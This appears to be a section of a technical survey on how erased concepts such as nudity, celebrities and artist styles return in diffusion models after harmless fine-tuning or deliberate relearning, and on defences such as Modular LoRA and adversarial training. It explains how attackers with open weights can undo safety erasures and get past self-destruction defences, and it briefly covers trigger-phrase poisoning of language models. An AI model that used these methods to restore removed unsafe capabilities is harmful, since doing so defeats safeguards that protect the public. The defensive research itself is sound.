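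Aladawi and colleagues give the condition with the opposite sign. They write that when the product is positive, fine-tuning lowers its own loss and raises the unlearning loss, but ordinary gradient descent would then lower both. The positive sign would be right if the second loss measured how badly the model draws golf balls, because that loss falls when the concept returns. This error does not affect their defence, which blocks weight changes along certain directions regardless of their sign.

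The condition has two limits. First, optimisers used in practice rescale the gradient, so a safer test is whether the actual change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, satisfies $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}^{\top}\Delta\theta > 0$. Second, if the erasure training ended exactly at a minimum, $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}$ is zero there, and so is the first-order change, whatever data is used for fine-tuning. The effect then depends on the second-order term, which cannot be negative at a minimum, so a small step from there can weaken the erasure or leave it unchanged, but cannot strengthen it.

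The condition also doesn't explain why resurgence happens so regularly. Two unrelated gradients in a space of hundreds of millions of weights would be almost perpendicular, and fine-tuning would be about as likely to strengthen the erasure as to weaken it. The gradients must therefore be related, possibly because erasure also damages other concepts. Erasing golf balls with ESD-u also made the model worse at drawing nine other kinds of object. Fine-tuning on pictures related to the damaged concepts lowers the loss by repairing them. If the same weights also suppress golf balls, like the shared gate in the toy model, the repair brings golf balls back too. If so, erasures that leave other concepts intact should survive harmless fine-tuning better.

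### Seven erasure methods after harmless training

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) coined the term "concept resurgence" in *Unstable Unlearning*, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2026. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods and repeated part of the work on version 2.1. The methods were ESD, UCE, MACE and SalUn; SDD, which trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt; SHS, which finds the weights most closely tied to the concept and retrains them; and EraseDiff, which treats forgetting the concept and keeping everything else as two nested optimisation problems.

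The tasks were to erase 100 celebrities together, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object together (automobiles, ships and birds), and several kinds of unsafe content. The team then fine-tuned each model on other material of the same broad type. They used 250 pictures of ten other celebrities after the celebrity erasure, and pictures of subjects such as trout, bees and roses after the object erasure. Most runs used LoRA for 1,000 steps, but for UCE the team updated all the weights. The table gives the percentage of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images in which a detector found the erased concept before and after fine-tuning.

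| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 0.0 → 35.5 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0.0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 2.3 → 3.0 |

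EraseDiff on objects is the clearest case. The erasure looked perfect, and harmless training reversed it almost completely. Some other rows are harder to interpret. SalUn had never really erased the three objects, so its rise to 91.3% is weak evidence of resurgence. The Iron Man figures have wide margins of error. UCE looks stable on unsafe content, where the rate went from 64.9% to 67.0%, but the starting rate was so high that there was hardly any erasure to undo.

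Results for celebrities were similar with version 2.1. ESD rose from 29.1% to 92.9%, and UCE from 0.2% to 0.4%. Iron Man did not return with either method.

In the celebrity task, the fine-tuning data that Suriyakumar and colleagues call unrelated still pairs a famous name with a face in every picture. The description fits trout and automobiles better, since they have less in common. Li and colleagues fine-tuned on just four pictures of a dog. After they used DreamBooth, the personalisation technique, an object erased with ESD appeared in 24% of images, up from 2%, while the same object erased with UCE appeared in 10%, up from 8%. All their rates on ordinary prompts are multiples of 2%, which would fit a test of 50 images, so the increase for UCE may be a single picture.

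Resurgence can also happen fast. In a MACE model with ten celebrities erased, Suriyakumar and colleagues found the erased faces in 12% of images after only 20 steps of fine-tuning. More steps and more training pictures increased the rate.

In a variant called "incidental" resurgence, the erased concept appears although nobody asked for it. After fine-tuning, one MACE model generated an automobile from a prompt for an airplane. In tests with 2,000 prompts, the highest rate of incidental resurgence was under 1%, and three of the seven methods showed none. But a user who never types the erased concept's name would probably discover only in this way that the concept had returned.

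### What made resurgence worse

Erasing more concepts at once made resurgence sharply worse for ESD but had no clear effect on the other six methods. ESD has no term that protects other concepts, so using it to erase 100 celebrity names may weaken the model's response to celebrity names in general, which could explain the difference. Fine-tuning on pictures of ten other celebrities would then be enough to restore that response. But SalUn and EraseDiff both train on material the model should retain, and the celebrities they erased also came back, so training on such material does not by itself prevent resurgence.

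How easily a concept returned also depended on which weights the erasure changed. Suriyakumar and colleagues compared versions of ESD on one celebrity and on Iron Man. Training the cross-attention weights gave most of the protection against resurgence, and training all the weights added only a little. Aladawi and colleagues likewise found that golf balls took more fine-tuning to return after ESD-x, which changes only the cross-attention weights, than after ESD-u, which changes all the others.

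UCE also edits only cross-attention, and its resistance follows partly from how that edit works. Suppose UCE has rewritten a matrix $W$ so that the text vector $c_i$ for "Van Gogh" produces the output for "art". Now the potter trains on a caption with text vector $c_j$. If $g$ is the gradient of her loss with respect to the matrix's output, one training step changes the output for "Van Gogh" by

$$W'c_i - Wc_i = -s\,g\,(c_j^{\top}c_i)$$

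The change is small if the two text vectors have little in common. It also points in the direction $g$, which reduces the error on pottery. UCE has overwritten the old output vector for "Van Gogh", and pottery pictures contain no information about it. The rest of the network may still be able to paint like Van Gogh, which is why an optimised text vector recovers so much from UCE models, but harmless training does not specifically train the network to link his name to his style again.

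This cannot be the full explanation, because ESD can change the same matrices and still loses its effect. Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture that UCE holds up because it maps a concept directly to a more general one, such as a celebrity to "a person". MACE instead edits the words around the concept and adds fine-tuning, which they think makes it more vulnerable. Nobody in these studies tested the conjecture by changing only the direct mapping.

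### Two attempts to find the cause

Suriyakumar and colleagues also analyse a much simpler model, in which the whole network is one matrix $W$ that predicts the noise as $Wx_t$. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the directions in picture space that belong to the erased concept, and let $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ be the projection onto them. Erasure counts as perfect if $W$ outputs nothing in those directions, so that $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the directions that the fine-tuning gradients span, and let $\gamma(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{C})$, between 0 and 1, measure the overlap of the two. They prove that part of the fine-tuning gradient then still lies in the erased directions:

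$$\|P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla\mathcal{L}\| \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{C})}$$

A second bound, on how far the weights move in response, divides the size of the gradient by the curvature of the loss. If the new pictures vary little in the erased directions, the loss is flat there and the weights must move further before it stops falling, so a weak gradient can cause a large change. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable.

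In this model, though, the overlap turns out not to matter. With $\Sigma_t$ for the average of $x_t x_t^{\top}$ over noisy training pictures, the gradient of the loss is $2(W\Sigma_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,I)$. Putting in $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$ leaves

$$P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla\mathcal{L} = -2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,P_{\mathcal{C}}$$

which is the same whatever the new pictures show. The reason is that the added noise covers every direction in picture space, so a network that predicts no noise in some of them makes errors there, and any further training corrects those errors. But becoming active again in the erased directions isn't the same as drawing the concept. If the new pictures have no content there, training teaches $W$ to treat whatever it finds in those directions as noise and to remove it. The linear model shows that later training won't leave an erased region alone. It does not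 show why golf balls in particular should return, and Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether their analysis extends to nonlinear networks.

Li and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning preserves and reuses stable attention heads, the ones that stay closest to the original model, so an erasure that relies on changing them is easy to reverse. To test this, they kept the 30 most stable heads fixed while erasing an object, then fine-tuned the model on the dog pictures. When no heads were fixed during erasure, fine-tuning raised the share of images containing the object from 0% to 34%. With the 30 heads fixed, the share reached only 6%.

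The comparison runs make that result weaker support than it first appears. Fixing 30 random heads gave 4%, and so did fixing the 30 least stable ones. Fixing the stable heads worked better against prompts optimised as attacks, where the rate after fine-tuning was 16%, compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable. But most of that gap existed before fine-tuning. Keeping part of the attention layers out of the erasure does seem to help, but there is little evidence that it must be the stable part. Li and colleagues also say that neither their method nor other erasure methods that change weights can guarantee resistance to explicit relearning, in which the training data push the model directly towards the erased concept.

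### Pokémon pictures and the early rise

In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) used ESD to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on cartoon pictures of Pokémon, which have little to do with nudity. Each step changed either all the weights or only a LoRA module. One program checked whether each generated image as a whole was unsafe, and another looked for exposed body parts.

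| Erasure | Fine-tuning | Unsafe images | Exposed body parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | All weights | 9.20% → 13.6% | 1.80% → 2.88% |
| All weights | LoRA | 9.20% → 8.92% | 1.80% → 2.28% |
| LoRA | LoRA | 3.90% → 20.02% | 0.74% → 5.78% |

The unerased model scored 73.58% and 33.36%, so even in the worst case the concept only partly returned. The two measures moved in opposite directions in the second row. Kim and colleagues warn that their detectors make mistakes and that small differences mean little, so probably not much changed there.

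Kim and colleagues suggest that erasure by LoRA is easier to reverse because it removes more. Another possible reason is that an erasure stored in a LoRA module is a low-rank matrix, which a second module of the same rank can cancel exactly. A change to all the weights usually has a higher rank, so a low-rank module can cancel only part of it. Three configurations are too few to decide between these explanations.

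Fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures does not by itself make a model produce more nudity. On another set of prompts, it lowered the share of images with exposed body parts from 56.5% to 47.0% in the unerased model, but raised it from 4.5% to 12.0% in the model erased with LoRA. This suggests that the fine-tuning was undoing the erasure.

The timing also fits this explanation. During training, Kim and colleagues tracked the share of unsafe images and how closely the output resembled the Pokémon pictures. The unsafe share rose steeply at the start, and the cartoon style appeared later. They infer that the weights first drift back towards their state before erasure, then adapt to the new data. Repairing what the erasure disturbed may be the quickest way to lower the loss at first, because the original model already had a good solution close by, while a new style takes longer to learn.

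The detailed timing comes from a single prompt, and the drift is inferred from images, since the comparison did not measure how far the weights were from the original ones. The result also depends on when training stops, because with small training sets the share of unsafe images rose early and then fell as the model overfitted to its few pictures.

A more direct test used the fine-tuning module itself. Write $W_0$ for the original weights, $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$ for the LoRA module that performs the erasure, and $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$ for the module trained on Pokémon afterwards. Suppose that fine-tuning, besides learning a style $S$, cancelled 40% of the erasure:

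$$\Delta W_{\text{ft}} = S - 0.4\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$$

The finished model would be $W_0 + 0.6\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}} + S$, with a weakened erasure. Subtracting the fine-tuning module from the original model would give $W_0 + 0.4\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}} - S$, in which the concept should be partly erased even without the safety module. Kim and colleagues tried the subtraction and found that it partly suppressed nudity. The 40% is only for illustration, but their result supports the idea that the Pokémon module had learned part of the erasure's inverse.

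Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned FLUX.1, a newer model, on the Pokémon pictures. When prompted for a portrait signed by the artist, the model included a signature in 3% of images before fine-tuning and 25% after 2,000 steps, although the Pokémon pictures contained no signatures or text. FLUX.1 must therefore have kept the ability to draw signatures. It is less clear whether this counts as resurgence, because the developer has not said how it trained the model or whether it suppressed signatures on purpose. Fine-tuning also moved the output towards illustration, and illustrations on the web often carry signatures, so the change in style may explain some of the increase.

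### Modular LoRA

If fine-tuning learns to cancel the erasure, one remedy is to take the erasure away while fine-tuning happens. Kim and colleagues call their version Modular LoRA. The developer first trains the safety module $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$ as usual, then detaches it and trains the new module on the original weights alone. This second module, $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}^{\star}$, never meets the erasure and has nothing to repair. Before anyone uses the model, the developer adds both:

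$$W^{\star} = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{ft}}^{\star}$$

The next table compares this with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, where the safety module stays attached. The results after fine-tuning are averages over three sets of cartoon and anime-style pictures. Lower is better throughout.

| Erasure | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary LoRA | Modular LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, Van Gogh's style | CLIP score | 0.171 | 0.199 | 0.165 |
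| ESD, nudity | Images flagged | 4.5% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| SDD, nudity | Images flagged | 3.7% | 29.1% | 1.8% |
| ESD, other harmful content | Images flagged | 41.4% | 66.6% | 48.7% |

Modular LoRA prevents most of the rise, and in a separate DreamBooth test the model matched the new subject about as well as with full fine-tuning. The last row still goes up by about seven points, where the erasure was weak to begin with. The Van Gogh figures are hard to interpret because, as Kim and colleagues note, a cartoon style simplifies the pictures and lowers the CLIP score. A drop from 0.171 to 0.165 therefore need not mean that less of Van Gogh's style is left.

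Two modules trained separately may not work well together. The new module might change the activity that the safety module relies on. Kim and colleagues found little interference in their tests but describe the method as an intermediate solution, so a careful developer would still test each combined model for the erased concept.

The method suits a company that runs a fine-tuning service. The company keeps $W_0$ on its own machines, trains each customer's module on it, and attaches a safety module that the customer cannot detach before allowing the customer to generate anything. The company should still screen uploads for the erased concept, which Kim and colleagues consider easier than detecting the harmless data that cause resurgence.

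Releasing the weights removes this advantage. An honest user who wants to follow the procedure locally needs $W_0$ and $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$ as separate files, and $W_0$ is the unerased model. An adversary with the same files can leave the safety module off and use $W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{ft}}^{\star}$, or $W_0$ alone, without relearning anything. The developer could merge the safety module into the weights before release, but then the honest user can't detach it either, and her fine-tuning can again undo the erasure. Kim and colleagues accept that malicious users can remove such safeguards from open models and place that problem outside the scope of their work.

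## Deliberate relearning: the order of the data and the role of regularisation

An adversary who holds the released weights wants golf balls back. She also wants a model that still draws everything else properly, because a generator that has lost its other abilities is of little use to her. Both aims fit into one objective, which she minimises starting from the erased weights $\theta_e$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{relearn}}(\theta) + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

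The relearning term is low when the model draws golf balls on request. The preservation term, a form of regularisation, is low when the model's other abilities are intact, and $\mu$ sets its weight. Erasure methods that use a retain set minimise an objective of the same form, but they aim to stop the model from drawing golf balls.

She can also choose a curriculum, meaning an order for the training data, for example from unrelated to closely related material. If the stages are $\mathcal{D}_1, \dots, \mathcal{D}_K$, each one starts from the weights that the last one left:

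$$\theta_k = \text{Train}(\theta_{k-1};\, \mathcal{D}_k), \qquad \theta_0 = \theta_e$$

The revival point is the first stage $k$ at which the erased concept passes set detection thresholds.

### Why order and preservation might matter

Simple fine-tuning often restores the erased concept in an ordinary erased model, so neither a curriculum nor a preservation term is necessary. They might matter more if the developer has prepared the model to resist fine-tuning attacks. The reasons for thinking so are theoretical and have not been tested on image generators.

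The order of the data could matter because some developers simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights until those attacks fail. Each simulated attack starts at or near the weights that the developer is about to release. If the adversary trains on pottery and then on other sports before she trains on golf balls, the erased concept, those earlier stages will already have moved the weights, perhaps out of the region where the defence works. But the move may also be too small to matter, or in directions unrelated to the defence. Finding out which is true requires measuring how wide that region is.

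The argument about preservation concerns self-destruction, the defence in which Gao and colleagues arrange for the loss on related harmless concepts to rise as the relearning loss falls. A preservation term pushes directly against that rise. Write $g_r$ for the gradient of the relearning loss and $g_k$ for the gradient of the preservation loss. A small step of size $s$ on the combined objective changes the two losses by about

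$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{relearn}} \approx -s\,(\|g_r\|^2 + \mu\, g_r^{\top}g_k), \qquad \Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} \approx -s\,(g_r^{\top}g_k + \mu\,\|g_k\|^2)$$

Self-destruction means that $g_r^{\top}g_k$ is negative. Suppose $g_r = (2, 0)$ and $g_k = (-1, 1)$, so the product is −2. With $\mu = 0$ and $s = 0.01$, the relearning loss falls by 0.04 and the preservation loss rises by 0.02, as the defender intended. With $\mu = 1.5$, both losses fall by 0.01. To first order, some value of $\mu$ lowers both losses unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. A defender would find that hard to arrange with hundreds of millions of weights.

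The drawback in this example is that relearning is four times slower, and that delay may be all the defender needs. The calculation also covers only a single step. A defence could still lead the adversary, many steps later, to a point where she can't improve further on golf balls without damaging something else.

If she writes the preservation term as a penalty on distance from the released weights, it hinders relearning, because those weights contain the erasure. In the toy model of a gate and a feature, the golf ball feature was 2, the target was 2 and erasure had set the gate $a$ to 0. Adding a penalty of $\tfrac12\mu a^2$ moves the best value of the gate from 1 to $4/(4+\mu)$, so with $\mu = 4$ the gate opens only halfway.

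### Ten subjects related to golf balls

The best-known curriculum experiment on image generators is in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, by George and colleagues. They asked a language model for ten subjects related to golf balls, in five levels of decreasing similarity: golf club, golf tee, driving range, miniature golf, tennis ball, baseball glove, soccer ball, frisbee, yoga mat and piano keyboard. They generated 50 pictures of each subject with Stable Diffusion 3, using captions that did not mention golf balls. For subjects such as the golf club, where a ball might easily appear, they also instructed the generator to leave it out. They then used a classifier to screen the pictures for any remaining golf balls.

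They erased golf balls from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods and fine-tuned each erased model on one subject after another. They tested for golf balls by generating five images for each of 20 prompts. They used the same two thresholds for revival as Aladawi and colleagues later did, here a CLIP score of 0.31 and recognition in 30% of images. Before erasure, the model scored 0.33 and 98%. Concept ablation (CA) teaches a model to draw a different, usually broader, concept in place of the erased one.

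| Method | Golf balls before | After 4 subjects | After 7 | After 10 | CLIP score, before → after 10 | Revival point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0% | 34% | 53% | 54% | 0.26 → 0.33 | 4 |
| SalUn | 0% | 35% | 53% | 46% | 0.29 → 0.33 | 3 |
| MACE | 0% | 11% | 15% | 15% | 0.27 → 0.30 | none |
| UCE | 1% | 1% | 10% | 11% | 0.26 → 0.28 | none |
| Receler | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 0.24 → 0.30 | none |
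| SPM | 29% | 65% | 63% | 53% | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0 |
| CA | 63% | 63% | 95% | 96% | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0 |

ESD-u gives the clearest result. No test image showed a golf ball before fine-tuning, and 54% did at the end, although the training pictures were supposed to contain none. If the screening worked, the model must have kept most of what it needed to draw a golf ball. A classifier can miss a small white ball in the grass of a driving range, but a few such misses seem unlikely to explain the rise.

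The results for CA and SPM are less informative because neither method had properly erased golf balls to begin with. Strictly, SPM's 29% is below the 30% needed for a revival point of 0. The revival points are also less precise than they look. With 100 test images, a measured rate of 34% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so another set of images could easily have put ESD-u's revival point a stage earlier or later.

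Other concepts behaved differently under the same treatment. In a model erased with ESD, dogs went from 18% to 100% and passed both thresholds after two subjects, while Pikachu needed eight subjects and reached only 39%. With UCE, Pikachu stayed at 2%. Results for golf balls therefore don't reliably generalise to every erased object.

### Near to far, or far to near?

The order in which George and colleagues presented the ten subjects is unclear. In two places they say the subjects ran from least to most similar to the erased concept, which would put the piano keyboard near the start and the golf club near the end. Elsewhere they say the subjects ran from semantically closest to most distant, which would put the golf club first.

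What these results suggest depends on the order of the subjects. ESD-u gained 34 percentage points over the first four subjects, 19 over the next three and 1 over the last three. Closeness seems to matter a lot if golf clubs and tees came first, because the concept then returned mainly during training on closely related pictures, and yoga mats and pianos added almost nothing. If pianos and yoga mats came first, closeness seems hardly to matter, because golf balls had already passed the thresholds before training reached golf courses, and the most closely related pictures added only one point.

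Aladawi and colleagues later ran a ten-stage curriculum of the same kind, which they describe as starting with the closest material. In their ESD-u model, golf balls revived at the first stage, after only 50 pictures, and recognition peaked at 75%. George and colleagues' model took four stages to revive golf balls. Van Gogh's style, however, revived one stage earlier in George and colleagues' ESD-u model, at the fifth stage, than in Aladawi and colleagues', at the sixth. This doesn't fit the explanation that golf balls took longer in George and colleagues' model because their curriculum started with the most distant material.

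The two teams also started from erasures of very different quality. Before fine-tuning, George and colleagues' UCE model drew golf balls in 1% of images, compared with 80% for Aladawi and colleagues' model. For Van Gogh, George and colleagues had the weaker erasure, at 31% compared with 11%. A difference in revival points could therefore come from how each team set up the erasure rather than from the order of the images.

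Aladawi and colleagues suggest that styles return later than objects because styles depend on more parts of the network. Their ESD-u results fit this explanation. But when George and colleagues used SalUn, Van Gogh's style passed the thresholds after one subject and golf balls only after three. The erasure method seems to matter at least as much as the type of concept.

It is unclear even how to measure closeness between concepts. George and colleagues compared the subjects' names with a text-embedding model, which captures meaning rather than appearance. A golf club is close to a golf ball in meaning, but an egg looks more like one. When Aladawi and colleagues chose reference concepts for a defence that restricts how the weights can move, visually similar things such as pearls and eggs protected the erasure of golf balls better than other sports balls did. *Rethinking Benign Relearning*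 (2026) reports a related result for language models, in which forgotten information was brought back by texts in the same format about different people or things, but not by texts about the same ones in a different format. Ordering a curriculum by similarity in meaning may therefore not order it by the kind of similarity that brings an erased concept back.

### How the thresholds can mislead

Requiring both a high CLIP score and a positive classifier result guards against false alarms, but it can also hide a recovery. When George and colleagues tested models from which nudity had been erased, the classifier's detection rate for Receler rose from 0% to 61% over the ten stages. They still list Receler as robust because its CLIP score rose only from 0.23 to 0.28, below the 0.30 threshold. They also list MACE as robust, although its detection rate rose from 16% to 70%.

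The classifier may have been wrong about some of these images. But the CLIP score compares an image with its whole prompt, so it can stay low because the model has become worse at the rest of the scene. Despite the low CLIP score, a developer who needs to keep a concept out should treat a rise from 0% to 61% as a failed erasure until someone has looked at the images.

The same rule can make a revival look later than it was. After ESD erased the actor Brad Pitt, the classifier recognised him in 39% of images after four subjects and 50% after seven, compared with 68% for the unerased model. The official revival point was eight subjects, when the CLIP score caught up. Publishing both measures at every stage, next to the unerased model's results, avoids this problem and takes no extra work.

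### The same pictures in shuffled order

George and colleagues did not report training on the same 500 pictures in random order, the control that would reveal an effect of order. Without it, the rise from one stage to the next could come from the amount of training alone. After the fourth stage, a model has trained on four times as many pictures as after the first, and Suriyakumar and colleagues found that more steps and more pictures increase resurgence.

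George and colleagues fine-tuned fresh copies of the erased models on each subject separately, until the CLIP score passed its threshold. This can identify which subjects restore the golf ball concept fastest, but not whether training on frisbees first changes how a model responds to later training on golf clubs.

A proper comparison would use the same erased model and the same pictures for every run, with equal numbers of training steps. One run would go from near to far, another from far to near, and several would mix the subjects at random. If $A(\pi)$ is the share of images that show a golf ball after training in order $\pi$, the effect of a curriculum is

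$$A(\pi_{\text{curriculum}}) - \text{average of } A(\pi_{\text{random}})$$

Experimenters can only sample the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten subjects, but they can test all six orders of three tasks. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned two language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on code, summaries in German and science questions in every possible order. In all six orders, both models ended up complying with more harmful requests than before. The size of the increase depended on the order, and much of the variation was associated with which task came last.

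That experiment shows that order can matter, but all three of its tasks were harmless. The claim about defended models concerns an adversary who trains first on harmless material and then on the erased concept. No published experiment seems to isolate this order on an image generator. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) comes closest, since it considers attackers who may alter the released model before fine-tuning begins. But that alteration need not be harmless training, and testing it would not compare different orders of the same data.

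*The Illusion of Unlearning* can't fill this gap even if someone settles the question of the order, because its erased models had no defence that rehearsed fine-tuning and so no rehearsed region for the weights to leave. A test of the idea would need a defended model and a harmless target such as golf balls. It would compare training on golf balls alone with the same training after a harmless stage. It would also need to check the model between the harmless stage and the golf-ball training, in case ordinary resurgence had already brought golf balls back.

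Language models provide some indirect evidence, which does not favour a gradual order. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments in which attackers hide harmful examples in a model's fine-tuning data so that a trigger phrase later unlocks harmful answers. The attacks worked best when the harmful examples were spread evenly through the data. Placing them all at the end worked about as well only if there were enough of them, and a longer harmless stage beforehand increased the number needed. This evidence is indirect because learning a trigger is not the same as recovering an erased concept.

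Some researchers working on defences for language models have also tested two-stage attacks. In one test, reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), the attacker trained the model on the forbidden material first and then on harmless material, the reverse of a gradual curriculum.

### When preservation brings the concept back

The adversary's objective has separate terms for relearning the erased concept and preserving the model's other abilities, but the preservation term may also contribute to relearning. If she preserves those abilities by training on harmless pictures, she is doing what an honest user does, and Suriyakumar and colleagues found that this alone can restore an erased concept.

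Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, turn this into a deliberate attack. Their attacker has the model's weights after erasure, but has no pictures of the erased concept and does not know what it is. He fine-tunes the model on general material similar to the retain set, using the ordinary training loss. This drops the relearning term from the objective above and keeps only the preservation term. In one demonstration, a model from which SalUn had erased Van Gogh's style produced images in that style again, although the fine-tuning material contained nothing like it.

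Yuan and colleagues attribute relearning to two features of the erasure. First, the losses used to forget a concept often have no stable minimum. For example, a method that maximises the error on golf balls can always make the error larger, so training stops at an arbitrary point. Second, the retain loss keeps the erased model's weights close to the original ones, so further training on harmless material can move them back.

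This account agrees with what Siddiqui and colleagues saw in image classifiers, where forgotten pictures came back most strongly after methods that had barely changed the weights. If it is right, developers face a trade-off, because regularisation that protects the model's other abilities also makes the erasure easier to reverse. But the retain loss can't be the whole cause, because ESD in its original form has none and is among the easiest methods to reverse. Yuan and colleagues' general formula does give ESD a retain loss.

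A preservation term can also protect the erasure if it penalises departures from the model's own earlier behaviour, as the toy calculation with the half-open gate suggested. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested a similar penalty as a defence. While fine-tuning their language models, they penalised departures from the original model's outputs on 500 stored requests, which largely prevented the loss of safety. Averaged over three task orders, Mistral's rate of harmful compliance ended 5.4 percentage points below its original level, while its refusals of harmless requests rose by 5.1 points. However, 350 of the 500 requests were harmful ones that the original model had refused, so the penalty directly reinforced those refusals. An adversary would choose other examples, and a penalty on harmless requests alone might protect much less.

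The effect of regularisation on relearning depends on which behaviour it preserves and whether the model had already lost the concept when that behaviour was recorded.

### Direct relearning on FLUX and Stable Diffusion

*Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied one direct relearning method to both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev, which has a newer architecture. It covered six erasure methods for nudity and three for artists' styles. A style counted as recovered if a 129-category classifier ranked the artist in its top three. The table gives average attack success rates before and after relearning.

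| Erased concept | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 7.6% → 50.5% | 8.6% → 40.3% |
| Van Gogh's style | 5.3% → 22.0% | 9.3% → 48.7% |
| Picasso's style | 11.3% → 73.3% | 16.0% → 85.3% |

FLUX's newer architecture does not by itself prevent erased concepts from being restored. Recovery of nudity was higher on FLUX than on Stable Diffusion. Recovery of Van Gogh's style was much lower on FLUX, but the 22% rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the unerased FLUX passes the same test.

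The erasure methods ranked differently on the two models. MACE had the lowest rate of the six after relearning on Stable Diffusion, at 20.0%, and the highest on FLUX, at 58.3%. Some of these methods were designed for only one of the two architectures, so Tae and colleagues had to adapt them for the other, and an adaptation may be weaker than the original. In any case, a developer can't assume that a method that resists relearning on Stable Diffusion will also resist it on FLUX.

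Recovery depended heavily on the content of the training pictures. When Tae and colleagues replaced pictures of the erased concept with unrelated ones, recovery fell by about two thirds on Stable Diffusion, and on FLUX it fell to roughly the level of the erased model before relearning. This comparison varied the pictures but not their order, so it doesn't help decide whether a curriculum works.

The attack also did not need a preservation term to protect the models' general abilities. Tae and colleagues used only a relearning term in the loss, and they report that those abilities still held up better than under an earlier relearning method in 30 of 36 comparisons. This fits the idea that preservation matters mainly when the attacked models are designed to self-destruct, since these models were not.

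### Relearning with the original model at hand

In these tests, the attacker also has the original, unerased model and trains the erased model to match its predictions. The attacker doesn't need to attack the erased model, because the original can already generate the concept.

Recovery is also weak evidence of what the erased model had kept, because the model may have learned the concept anew from the original. The same is probably true of Liu and Zhang's reversed version of ESD. In the extreme case, the attacker could copy the original's weights over the erased ones, which would restore every concept but provide no evidence of how well the erasure had worked.

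The test is still useful because it shows that further training can restore the concept in these erased models, and that the same objective works on two quite different architectures. It also sets a demanding standard for defences, since an erasure that resisted an attacker with the original model as a teacher would very probably resist the same attacker without it. Failure is much less informative, because the concept could have remained in the weights or come from the teacher.

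Separating these explanations requires either a control model that never learned the concept or training material that cannot teach it. Yuan and colleagues used such material, so their attack gives better evidence of suppression, even though the attacker has far less to work with. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) applies the same principle to language models. It fine-tunes them on paragraphs that discuss an erased subject but don't directly answer the test questions, and treats any recovery as a sign that the information was still there. The paragraphs could still help a model guess some answers, so choosing the material requires care.

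A close resemblance between a relearned model's pictures and the original model's also suggests that the model has returned to an old solution rather than learned a new one. For example, it might draw a golf ball in the same position and the same light as the original. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) reports a close resemblance after relearning on Stable Diffusion, whichever erasure method had been used. But if the pictures used for relearning came from the original model, or the original served as the teacher, the pictures would probably look alike either way.

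## Training against a simulated attacker: meta-unlearning and self-destruction

Most erasure methods train a model to behave well at release but do nothing to make later relearning harder. A developer can instead simulate an attack on her own model during training and adjust the weights so that the same attack works less well next time. Researchers call this adversarial training. Which attacks it protects against depends on what the simulated attacker can change.

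### Hostile prompts and hostile weight updates

In AdvUnlearn, a method from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, the simulated attacker can change only the prompt. Let $c_e$ be the concept's name. An inner search looks for the altered prompt $c^*$ that best brings the concept back, and an outer step trains the model to erase the concept under that prompt too:

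$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{u}}(\theta, c^*) \quad\text{where}\quad c^* = \arg\min_{c'\,\text{near}\,c_e} \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(\theta, c')$$

The attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ is low when the erased model's noise prediction for the altered prompt matches the original model's prediction for the concept. The outer loss is ESD's loss plus a retain term. The retain term was necessary because erasing nudity without it raised FID to 26.48, from 18.18 for plain ESD. Training the text encoder instead of the denoising network improved resistance to prompts the most.

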